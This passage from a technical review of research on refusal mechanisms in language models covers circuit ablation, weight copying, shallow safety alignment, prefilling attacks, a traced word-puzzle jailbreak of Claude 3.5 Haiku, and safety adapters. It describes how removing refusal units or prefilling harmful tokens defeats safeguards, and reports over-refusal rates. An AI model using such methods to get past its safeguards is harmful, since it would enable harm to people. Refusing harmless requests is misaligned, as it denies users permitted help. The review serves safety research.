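Removing the circuits raised attack success to about 90 percent in all three models. Removing random MLP units had much less effect in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen it raised attack success from 32.7 to 64.2 percent, more than half the increase from removing the circuit. Qwen's refusals are evidently easy to disrupt by removing MLP units, even randomly chosen ones. The researchers used only one random set per model, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between sets.

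The models could still write harmful answers without the circuits, often to requests they had refused before. The intact models therefore already had this ability, and changing less than 1 percent of the MLP units was enough to elicit it.

### Whether the search found refusal or built it

The ablation results show that the chosen units can control refusal, but not that they carry out refusal in the intact model. Choosing about 10,000 units out of a million so that a network produces refusals is a form of training, even though the weights don't change. The search might assemble the behaviour from units that normally do something else.

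Suppose an attention head, which the search cannot select, determines whether the intact model refuses. One MLP neuron adds 3 to the refusal score on every input and another subtracts 3, so together they don't change what the model does. The search puts the first neuron in the circuit and leaves out the second. The model refuses everything when only the first neuron is on. When the first neuron is removed, the second lowers the refusal score by 3 and the model answers everything. Removing other neurons at random has no effect.

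This model would pass all of Yu and colleagues' tests, even though the selected neuron does not help it distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The example is artificial, but Yang and colleagues found opposing neurons in real models in their toxicity experiments.

The experiment lacks a control that runs the isolated circuit on harmless requests. A circuit that contains the model's own mechanism for recognising harm should refuse few of them, but one the search assembled to produce stock refusals may refuse them all. The search's training data contain no harmless requests, so it doesn't favour the first kind of circuit. With more than 99 percent of its MLP units off, the network might also be able to do little more than repeat a familiar phrase.

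Yu and colleagues tested harmless requests only on whole models, before and after safety training. The whole Llama base model refused 0.8 percent of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest and 55.4 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The base model can therefore distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is unknown whether the isolated circuit can.

Another useful control would be to search for a mask that makes the base model give a response it otherwise never gives, such as the same sentence about the weather after every request. If a mask of similar size could do this, finding one for refusal would be little evidence of what the model had learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues' adapters restricted to the circuits test less directly whether these units matter for refusal.

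### Different circuits from the same model

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on the same version of a model, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 26 percent on average, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. For two circuits of equal size, this means that each shares about 41 percent of its units with the other. Two random sets that each contained 1 percent of the model's units would share only about 1 percent of theirs, so the searches selected some of the same units more often than chance would predict.

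Yu and colleagues interpret the low overlap as redundancy, meaning that the model contains several circuits that can each produce refusals alone. This is hard to reconcile with their ablation results, because removing a single circuit almost eliminated refusals, when the remaining circuits should still have produced them. All the circuits may depend on the units they share, or removing one circuit may leave the remaining units pushing the model towards an answer, as in the example of the opposing neurons. Removing only the shared units would help to distinguish these explanations.

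Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through safety training by training Llama-3-8B with SFT and repeating the search at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints was 98 percent at the beginning and fell to 78 percent after 20 checkpoints. Circuits found several checkpoints into training overlapped with the base model's circuit by about 60 percent.

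Starting a search from the previous circuit makes a high overlap more likely, so these figures are not comparable with the 26 percent from independent searches. Some of the drift may also come from the search itself. Rerunning the search on an unchanged checkpoint, starting from that checkpoint's own circuit, would measure how much. The fall from 98 to 78 percent still suggests that training changed which units the search selected.

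The old units may still be working even though the selected units changed. Testing the strengthening hypothesis would require removing the base model's circuit from the safety-trained model. The researchers looked for a new circuit at each checkpoint but did not report this test, so the drift could reflect either a strengthened version of the old mechanism or a replacement.

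## Where trained refusal sits in the network and in the answer

To test which weight changes from safety training produce refusals, researchers can copy part of an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart and count the added refusals. Comparing the two models' weights shows only what changed. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari ran this test in *Localizing Safety Alignment* and found that copying MLP weights added far more refusals than copying attention weights. Other researchers have found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Both findings matter for adapters because developers choose which layers to adapt, and the training data determine where in an answer the adapter learns to act.

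### Copying weights from an aligned model

Zong and colleagues used two unaligned models, each paired with an aligned version that had been given safety training. The first was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, paired with RealSafe-R1-7B, which was trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair, they took three collections of harmful requests and kept 30 from each that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. They later repeated the test on RealSafe with 100 requests chosen the same way. The table shows how many of these requests the unaligned model refused after receiving different parts of the aligned one.

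| Pair | Requests | Attention weights | MLP weights | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| | SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| | AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| | Larger set (100) | 8 | 61 | 24 | 44 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| | SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | AdvBench (30) | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

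Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights in every comparison. However, the MLP layers hold about seven times as many weights as the attention layers in the DeepSeek model and about four times as many in Llama, so copying them transfers much more of the network. The result therefore doesn't show that safety training favours MLP weights over an equal number of attention weights.

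Most of the Llama model's refusals on SGXSTest evidently depended on the new MLP and attention weights together. The complete aligned model refused all 30 requests, while the model with only the new MLP weights refused 4 and the model with only the new attention weights refused none.

The MLP weights also caused over-refusal. On 100 harmless requests chosen to reveal it, the DeepSeek model refused 33 after receiving RealSafe's MLP weights and 2 after receiving RealSafe's attention weights.

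The paper calls both unaligned models "base" models, but neither is clearly one in the sense used here. DeepSeek's model had already been through reasoning training. The safety-trained Llama started from Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the unaligned Llama was also that version, it had already learned to refuse many requests. If it was the pretrained version, the copied weights carried general instruction training as well as safety training.

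### How much depends on layers 8 to 11

To find out which layers matter most, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. They copied in the block that restored the most refusals, then the block that restored the most additional refusals, and so on. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and 30-request set.

The advantage of these layers was often small. On the larger set they restored 13 refusals out of 100, while layers 20 to 23 restored 11. On SGXSTest, five blocks tied at 3 refusals in the DeepSeek model, and no single block restored any in Llama. The choice there depended on a tie-break that favoured the block with more safe answers that weren't refusals. The second half of RealSafe's layers also restored more refusals on the larger set than the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, but in Llama nearly all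 the refusals restored by either half came from the first.

Copying more aligned layers sometimes reduced refusals. In the DeepSeek model, refusals on TwinPrompt rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. Zong and colleagues concluded that blocks can interfere with each other, but chance could explain much of this. The models chose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different counts on different runs. Once all seven blocks have been copied, the order of copying makes no difference to the model, yet on one test of over-refusal the researchers report 3, 3 and 6 refusals out of 30 for three different orders.

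The search method adds to the problem because at each step it keeps the highest count among several candidates, which favours lucky runs. At the last step only one candidate remains, so we should expect a small fall even if no block does any harm. On the larger set, the count fell from 64 to 61.

There is better evidence that blocks can reinforce each other's effects. On the larger set, no single block restored more than 13 refusals, but the best pair in the search restored 29.

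### Three ways of training the same base models

Where refusal ends up may also depend on how a model learns it. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, starting from the base versions, in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT. The second was SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines the SFT loss with a comparison between a better and a worse answer:

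L = ℓ(y⁺) − β log σ( log[ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

Here ℓ(y⁺) is the usual training loss on the safe answer, and y⁻ is the harmful answer. The term odds(y) is P(y)/(1 − P(y)), where P(y) is the model's average probability per token for answer y. The constant β, 0.1 in this study, sets the weight of the comparison. Unlike DPO, ORPO does not use a frozen copy of the model.

Nguyen and colleagues appear to have used full fine-tuning. They write that they trained the models "fully from base models", and their appendix lists the learning rate, batch size and other settings but no adapter rank or scaling constant.

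The training data were closely but not perfectly matched, so differences between ORPO and the other methods could come partly from the data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless requests and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every request, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching the 4,000 to the original BeaverTails data.

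The table gives attack success on two sets of harmful requests, and over-refusal on the harmless questions in XSTest. StrongREJECT contains 60 requests in seven formats, including plain wording, role play and encoded text. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 requests written to get around safety training.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
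| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
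| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

In all three models, ordinary SFT led to more over-refusal than the other methods, and on StrongREJECT it also left the highest attack success. A model that refuses more often is therefore not necessarily better at recognising harm. Reasoning helped greatly on StrongREJECT but made little difference on WildJailbreak, where attack success against Llama was 47.8 percent without reasoning and 45.3 percent with it.

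### Different methods, different circuits

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP layers that affect refusal. A positive effect means a component supports refusal on harmful requests, and a negative effect means it opposes refusal.

In Llama after SFT, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 that opposed refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 dominated (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers.

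The head in layer 30 opposed refusal after all three kinds of training, though less strongly after SFT with reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). The three models share only their base model and some of their data, so the head may have had this role before safety training and may now compete with trained refusal. Testing this would require the same measurement in the base model, which the paper does not report.

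The other two models showed different patterns. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested, while SFT with reasoning produced a few MLP layers with strong effects, some supporting refusal and some opposing it. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after every kind of training. The ranking of components was uncertain in some cases. When the researchers recalculated Gemma's ranking on random resamples of their prompts, its average correlation with the original was 0.93 after SFT with reasoning, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO.

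All the models showed their largest effects in late layers, which seems to conflict with the emphasis on layers 8 to 11 in the copying experiments. The test itself may explain part of this. Replacing the whole end-of-prompt residual stream after the last layer makes the model respond exactly as it would to the harmless request, no matter which layers created the difference. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects. The copying experiments instead test which weights bring refusals with them. Safety training could change weights in layer 9 so that they strengthen a signal of harm, which a component in layer 30 could then turn into a refusal.

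Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the circuits explain which attacks work. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to requests framed as role play or in similar ways, which they attribute to refusal being concentrated in attention heads. But this doesn't explain Gemma's vulnerability, because they also found that its circuit after SFT was evenly spread, much like its circuit after ORPO. The ORPO version complied with none of the StrongREJECT requests, while the SFT version complied with 50 to 60 percent of some kinds of reframed requests.

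### Safety in the first few words

The effects of safety training can also be concentrated in one part of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals tend to open in the same way. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the base Llama-2-7B model's answers with such a phrase and let it continue. The base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time without such an opening, 16.4 percent after "I cannot", and 2.1 percent after "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training could achieve much of its effect just by making the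 opening more likely.

To see whether training does this, Qi and colleagues compared how aligned and base models predict each successive token of a harmful answer. At position k they measured

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

where x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far, and D_KL is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its next words much as the base model does.

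The training loss permits this because making the first token of a harmful answer unlikely is enough to make the whole answer unlikely. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.2, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. If training reduces the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0002. The model now looks safe in an ordinary test, but it is still just as able to continue the answer once the first token is given.

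Harmful responses become much more likely once something gets the model past the opening of its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with almost none of the harmful requests in the ordinary test. When the answer already contained 5 tokens of a harmful response, the model continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 percent. Some of the other answers recovered, so the later part of the answer had some protection.

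### Why later words change less

Qi and colleagues point out that human writers don't normally produce an answer that begins to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse, so the SFT data doesn't teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers) has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

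Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, offer an explanation based on gradients, the signals that tell training how to change each weight. They argue that the gradients are stronger for early tokens, partly because early tokens influence all the later ones. Later positions therefore receive too little training and keep the base model's preferences. To find these preferences, they define the "base-favored" tokens at position t as

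Bₜ = { v : π_base(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) > π_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) }

or, in words, every token v that the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does. After harmful openings, they counted about 45 such tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones. In harmless contexts the counts were 30 and 25. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting.

These counts support the explanation only weakly. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so whenever the two models differ, some tokens must be more likely in the base model. A high count may therefore mean that training changed the model a lot, and the counts are highest at the early positions, where Bach and colleagues think training had the most effect. The count also falls with position in harmless contexts, so some of the decline is probably unrelated to safety. The researchers also compared the base version of Llama-3.1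 with the instruction-trained version of the earlier Llama-3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

Gradients probably do matter, but for a simpler reason. Once the model has written "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so there is little loss left to correct. And if the training data contain only refusals, no gradient comes from the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues measured gradients in the opposite situation, when they trained an aligned model on harmful answers, and found the largest ones at the first few tokens, where refusals and harmful answers differ most.

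A second experiment by Bach and colleagues is more informative. While an aligned Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answer, they lowered the score of each base-favored token v by

c · [ score_base(v) − score_aligned(v) ]

where c is a constant. This exaggerates the differences that alignment had already made. When answers began with four tokens of a harmful response, the share that continued harmfully fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most results on general ability tests changed by no more than one or two points. The aligned model's preferences in the later part of the answer must therefore already have leaned towards safety, but too weakly to change what it wrote.

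*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports another sign of this hidden preference. As a harmful answer gets longer, a linear probe detects the harm in the model's activations more accurately. But the signal is clear mainly when the experimenter inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it is much fainter in the answer's own tokens. The model holds information that could support a refusal but seems to make little use of it in the middle of an answer.

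Training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, some of which came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary answers to harmless requests. The share of answers that continued harmfully after 5 harmful tokens fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and after 40 tokens from 57.0 to 4.5 percent, with little loss of general ability.

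Preference training can also affect later tokens in an answer, because the rejected answer contains a harmful continuation at every position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between token positions 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average across three models. Shallow safety is therefore common with current training but avoidable.

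### A refusal that had to wait for the end of a sentence

These experiments show that a harmful answer is hard to stop once it has begun, but they don't show what keeps it going. The clearest traced example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model that replaces the neurons with "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influence each other, then tested some of the results by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

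In one example, a request hid its dangerous topic in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, began to give harmful information, and refused in the next sentence. Tracing showed two separate failures. At first the model assembled the hidden word from its letters without representing what the word meant. Even after writing the word, it did not connect the topic with the request for instructions, and the features for harmful requests stayed weak. When the researchers activated a feature for the dangerous request at that point, the model could refuse immediately. The refusal mechanism worked, but it had not received the input that triggers it.

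The second failure came after the model had restated the request in its own words. By then it had recognised the harm, and features for the dangerous request were about 80 percent as active as on a plainly worded version, but the model usually finished its sentence anyway. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research, attributes this partly to general language features that promote correct grammar and consistency with what the model has already written. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences, and the model refused.

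Some of the mechanism is still unknown. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features but held the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, usually more directly. When they let the attention patterns change as well, it kept answering. Attention evidently plays an important part, but their method does not explain how attention patterns arise. They also say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so one traced example cannot show how common this kind of conflict is.

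The same pressure can prolong a refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary results, the model refused a harmless safety question and wrongly described it as a request to make something dangerous. Once the model had begun a refusal, it had to finish the sentence by naming what it was refusing, which favoured a harmful activity. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model usually stays safe after a refusing phrase, since a general ability to continue text supports whichever kind of answer the model has begun.

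Claude's grammar features probably come from pretraining, since every language model needs grammar, but the researchers did not compare the model with its base version. They found that features learned from pretraining text alone included many specific kinds of harm but very few refusals. They suggest that fine-tuning connects the specific harms to a general "harmful request" feature, which then triggers refusal. On this view, safety training adds a new connection between existing components, much as arithmetic training rewired existing components in the circuit studies.

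### What this means for an adapter on some layers

If a developer adapts only some layers, every layer below the lowest adapter computes the same thing as in the base model when given the same text. With adapters on layers 8 to 11 of a 32-layer model, this holds for layers 0 to 7, even partway through an answer. The adapters therefore have to detect harm from the output of the first eight layers, and the frozen later layers have to turn the adapters' output into a refusal.

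In the copying experiments, transferring all the weights of five consecutive layers restored only 8 of 100 refusals in the DeepSeek model, whether the layers came from the beginning, the middle or the end. This does not show that adapters on a few layers would fail, because the transferred weights had been trained together with changes in all the other layers, which were missing after the transfer. An adapter trains with the other layers frozen and can learn to work without such changes. In the misalignment experiments, rank-one adapters on just nine layers changed behaviour widely.

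Steering experiments are a better guide to where an adapter might be effective, because steering, like an adapter, adds something to the residual stream of a model whose weights stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction at different layers of their trained models and measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak requests. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the direction at layers 22 to 26 reduced attack success from 36.0 to 17.2 percent. Adding it at five later layers, where patching had shown the largest effects, reduced attack success only from 38.0 to 32.8 percent. Qwen after SFT showed the same contrast, but the more effective steering also cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59.0 to 30.0 percent. The layers where patching has the largest effects are therefore not necessarily the best ones to adapt.

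It is also unclear whether adapters should be placed on attention or MLP matrices. The copying results favour MLP matrices, but full training could change both, and MLP matrices contain most of the weights. An adapter restricted to attention might learn a different way to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the important components vary with the base model and the training method, so a placement that works for one adapter may not work for another.

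No choice of layers solves the problem of shallow safety, because an adapter acts on every token whichever layer it is in. If its training data contain only requests followed by refusals, it may fail to produce a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, just as it may fail to refuse an unusually worded request. Training it on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal would at least give it a chance to learn to refuse partway through.

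## Safety adapters measured on base and reasoning models

In the following experiments, researchers used an adapter for the safety training itself. Most of them wanted to know how to add refusal without losing other abilities, so they measured harmful answers, over-refusal and general skill. We have to infer from those measurements what happened to the circuits that produced harmful answers before the training.

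### An adapter confined to the refusal circuit

Yu and colleagues first searched each model's MLP units for a refusal circuit, then trained adapters that could write only to that circuit. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + MBA

where W stays frozen and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in the circuit and a 0 for every other unit. (The rank and α were both 16, so the usual factor α/r equals 1.) Multiplying by M sets every row of BA outside the circuit to zero. The mask does not restrict A, so the adapter can read any signal in its input, but in Llama-3-8B it can act on only 10,376 of about a million MLP units. The attention weights do not change at all. For comparison, an ordinary rank-16 adapter could change every MLP and attention matrix, and a control adapter used a mask with the same number of randomly chosen MLP units.

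In Llama-3-8B after SFT, attack success on HarmBench was 17.0 percent with the ordinary adapter and 5.7 percent with the confined one. Over-refusal on the harmless questions in XSTest rose from 0.8 to 18.8 percent with the ordinary adapter and to 1.6 percent with the confined one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.3 to 45.8 percent with the ordinary adapter and to 48.9 percent with the confined one.

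The table gives the results, in percent, for all six combinations of model and training method. The Mistral model is the instruction-trained version. Yu and colleagues did not report the random control on XSTest's harmful requests.

| Model and training | Measure | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random units | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | HarmBench attack success | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
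| | XSTest attack success | 64.5 | 50.5 | n/a | 62.0 |
| | Over-refusal | 0.8 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | HarmBench attack success | 50.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| | XSTest attack success | 64.5 | 53.0 | n/a | 48.5 |
| | Over-refusal | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | HarmBench attack success | 34.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| | XSTest attack success | 61.5 | 30.5 | n/a | 47.5 |
| | Over-refusal | 5.2 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
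| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | HarmBench attack success | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | XSTest attack success | 61.5 | 1.0 | n/a | 36.0 |
| | Over-refusal | 5.2 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | HarmBench attack success | 39.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| | XSTest attack success | 66.0 | 40.0 | n/a | 51.0 |
| | Over-refusal | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | HarmBench attack success | 39.6 | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.5 |
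| | XSTest attack success | 66.0 | 26.5 | n/a | 21.5 |
| | Over-refusal | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

On HarmBench, the confined adapter did better than the ordinary one in three settings, worse in two and equally well in one. The Llama SFT result is among the most favourable to the confined adapter, but the two adapters in that comparison were also trained differently. Yu and colleagues trained the confined one in batches of 16 examples instead of 4, so it got fewer updates for the same amount of data, and they chose a checkpoint from after its progress had levelled off. These training differences could account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

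### Harmful requests in harmless wording

On XSTest's disguised harmful requests, the ordinary adapter had lower attack success than the confined adapter in four of the six settings. In Llama after SFT, the confined adapter left attack success at 62.0 percent, only 2.5 points (5 of 200 requests) below the untrained model.

This would be expected if the confined adapter mainly amplifies a circuit that doesn't recognise such requests. The ordinary adapter lowered attack success from 64.5 to 50.5 percent, but much of its advantage in this setting may come from refusing more questions of every kind. Over-refusal rose by about 18 percentage points. If the adapter had made Llama refuse another 18 percent of all XSTest questions, harmful or not, attack success would have fallen to about 53 percent, close to the actual figure.

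Indiscriminate refusal explains much less of the ordinary adapter's advantage in the other three settings where it did better. By the same calculation, it would have left attack success at about 46 percent in Qwen after SFT (the actual figure was 30.5 percent), 42 percent in Qwen after DPO (actual 1.0 percent) and 61 percent in Mistral after SFT (actual 40.0 percent). In those models the ordinary adapter evidently learned to recognise many of the disguised requests, including some that the confined adapter missed.

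It is unclear which part of the ordinary adapter made the difference. It could change at least a hundred times as many MLP units, and it could also change attention, which might help the model combine "how to kill" with whatever comes next. An unmasked adapter on the MLP matrices alone would distinguish between these explanations, but Yu and colleagues did not train one.

### How much the choice of units matters

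The random control shows that low over-refusal does not depend on finding the refusal circuit. In four of the six settings, the adapter on random units refused fewer harmless questions than the adapter on the circuit. Most of the reduction in over-refusal seems to come from changing few units or from leaving attention unchanged.

The choice of units matters more for harmful requests. The circuit adapter had lower attack success on HarmBench than the random one in every setting except Qwen with DPO, where both reached zero. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four training seeds, which fix the randomness in a training run. Average attack success was 5.5 percent with the circuit adapter and 20.3 percent with the random one in Llama, 11.3 and 19.8 percent in Qwen, and 5.4 and 12.6 percent in Mistral. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 points, so a single run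 may not be representative. The Qwen run in the table, at 6.9 percent, was better than average.

Yu and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero for all three differences. They calculated the intervals by resampling the test requests, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The Llama difference is still clear after allowing for variation between seeds, at more than four standard errors, while the Mistral difference is about two. Another 18 Llama runs with random units support the Llama result, because their lowest attack success was 11.3 percent and the highest for any circuit run was 8.8 percent. The ordinary adapter was not included in the repeated runs, so its comparison with the confined adapter is based on single runs.

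These results partly support the strengthening hypothesis, which predicted that an adapter on the circuit would do about as well as an unrestricted one and better than one on random units. But training an adapter on random units was often enough to produce refusals, and in Llama after SFT it reduced attack success almost as much as the unrestricted adapter. The random adapter may have produced refusals by itself, or it may have sent a signal through the residual stream that triggered the base model's refusal circuit in later layers. Removing the circuit from the model with the random adapter would distinguish these explanations, since refusals should disappear only in the second case.

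Researchers disagree about whether base models already have a refusal circuit. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) looked for MLP neurons whose activity differed between contrasting prompts, in base and instruction-trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Switching these neurons off reduced refusals in the instruction-trained models but not in the base models, so the paper concludes that the refusal mechanism forms during alignment.

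The answer seems to depend on how researchers choose the components. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, ranked individual weights by how much a small change in each would affect a safety score. When they added noise to the top 1 percent in base Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench rose from 55.1 to 78.5 percent. Adding noise to a random 1 percent had no effect, and adding it to weights chosen by four other methods raised attack success to at most 56.0 percent. In the ordinary (dense) models they studied, many of the most important weights were in the middle layers' attention matrices, which Yu and colleagues' search could not select. A refusal circuit made only of MLP units may therefore leave out part of the mechanism.

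### Adapters on models that already refuse

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on three instruction-trained models. The safety data were 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. They fully fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on the safety data alone and one with 12,000 general-purpose examples added. They trained the adapter on the safety data alone. The table shows the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) results, in percent, on WildJailbreak and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

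| Model | Measure | Before | Full, safety data | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 40.05 | 0.05 | 16.25 | 7.80 |
| | Mathematics | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 18.30 | 0.05 | 15.30 | 0.45 |
| | Mathematics | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 56.70 | 0.00 | 29.35 | 7.15 |
| | Mathematics | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

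The adapters greatly reduced attack success with little loss in mathematics. Full fine-tuning on the safety data alone gave the lowest attack success but made the models much less useful. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3 percent. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that had merely forgotten the facts could still score about 25 percent by guessing. Llama's lower score suggests that it often gave no answer, and Mou and colleagues found by inspection that models trained this way frequently refused harmless instructions. Llama probably retained much of its knowledge but had a strong tendency to refuse.

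With DPO, the adapters left attack success much higher, at 29.40 percent in Qwen, 11.15 percent in Llama and 40.00 percent in Mistral. So even for the same base model, an adapter's low rank does not determine how safe the model becomes.

Mou and colleagues also added refusal training in stages, dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their data into three groups and training on one group at a time. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 40.05 percent to 32.55, 21.70 and then 14.55 in Qwen, and from 18.30 percent to 10.80, 5.75 and then 1.50 in Llama. This fits the idea that adapters often fail because a request does not trigger them, since training on each new kind of request should widen the range that does. But each stage also added more training, so showing that variety made the difference would require a control trained on the same amount of data from a single group.

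### Refusal training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training them to do this often weakens their refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether safety fine-tuning with LoRA can restore refusals without the damage to reasoning that full fine-tuning often causes. They used three models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1: two based on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one based on Llama, with 8 billion. In each training example, the model reasons in one sentence that it should not answer a harmful request, then refuses.

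The evaluation used StrongREJECT for safety and, for reasoning, competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming tasks. With rank-4 adapters on the MLP layers, the best checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model matched or slightly exceeded the original on mathematics and programming and were slightly worse on science. Their share of safe answers was about 3 percentage points lower than with full fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model was about as safe with adapters as with full fine-tuning, with a small loss in reasoning. Full fine-tuning reduced reasoning scores much more than the adapters did.

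Some of that larger loss was over-refusal. The standard programming test starts the model's answer with a phrase that leads into code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase because it made the fully fine-tuned models write code where they would often have refused without it. Those models could evidently still program better than their scores indicate.

Later experiments on the 14-billion-parameter model showed that a rank-1 adapter was enough, and narrowed down where the adapter needs to act. Adapting attention as well as the MLP layers made no clear difference. Neither did adapting only the MLP's "up" matrix, one of the two that feed the neurons, instead of all three MLP matrices. An adapter on the "down" matrix, which writes the neurons' output back to the residual stream, gave a worse balance of safety and reasoning. Adapting only the middle 16 of the 48 layers (17 to 32) worked better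 than adapting 16 early or late layers, and almost as well as adapting all 48.

### The explanation from rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the difference between the two methods by the rank of the weight change. They measured its stable rank, defined for a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … as

d = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

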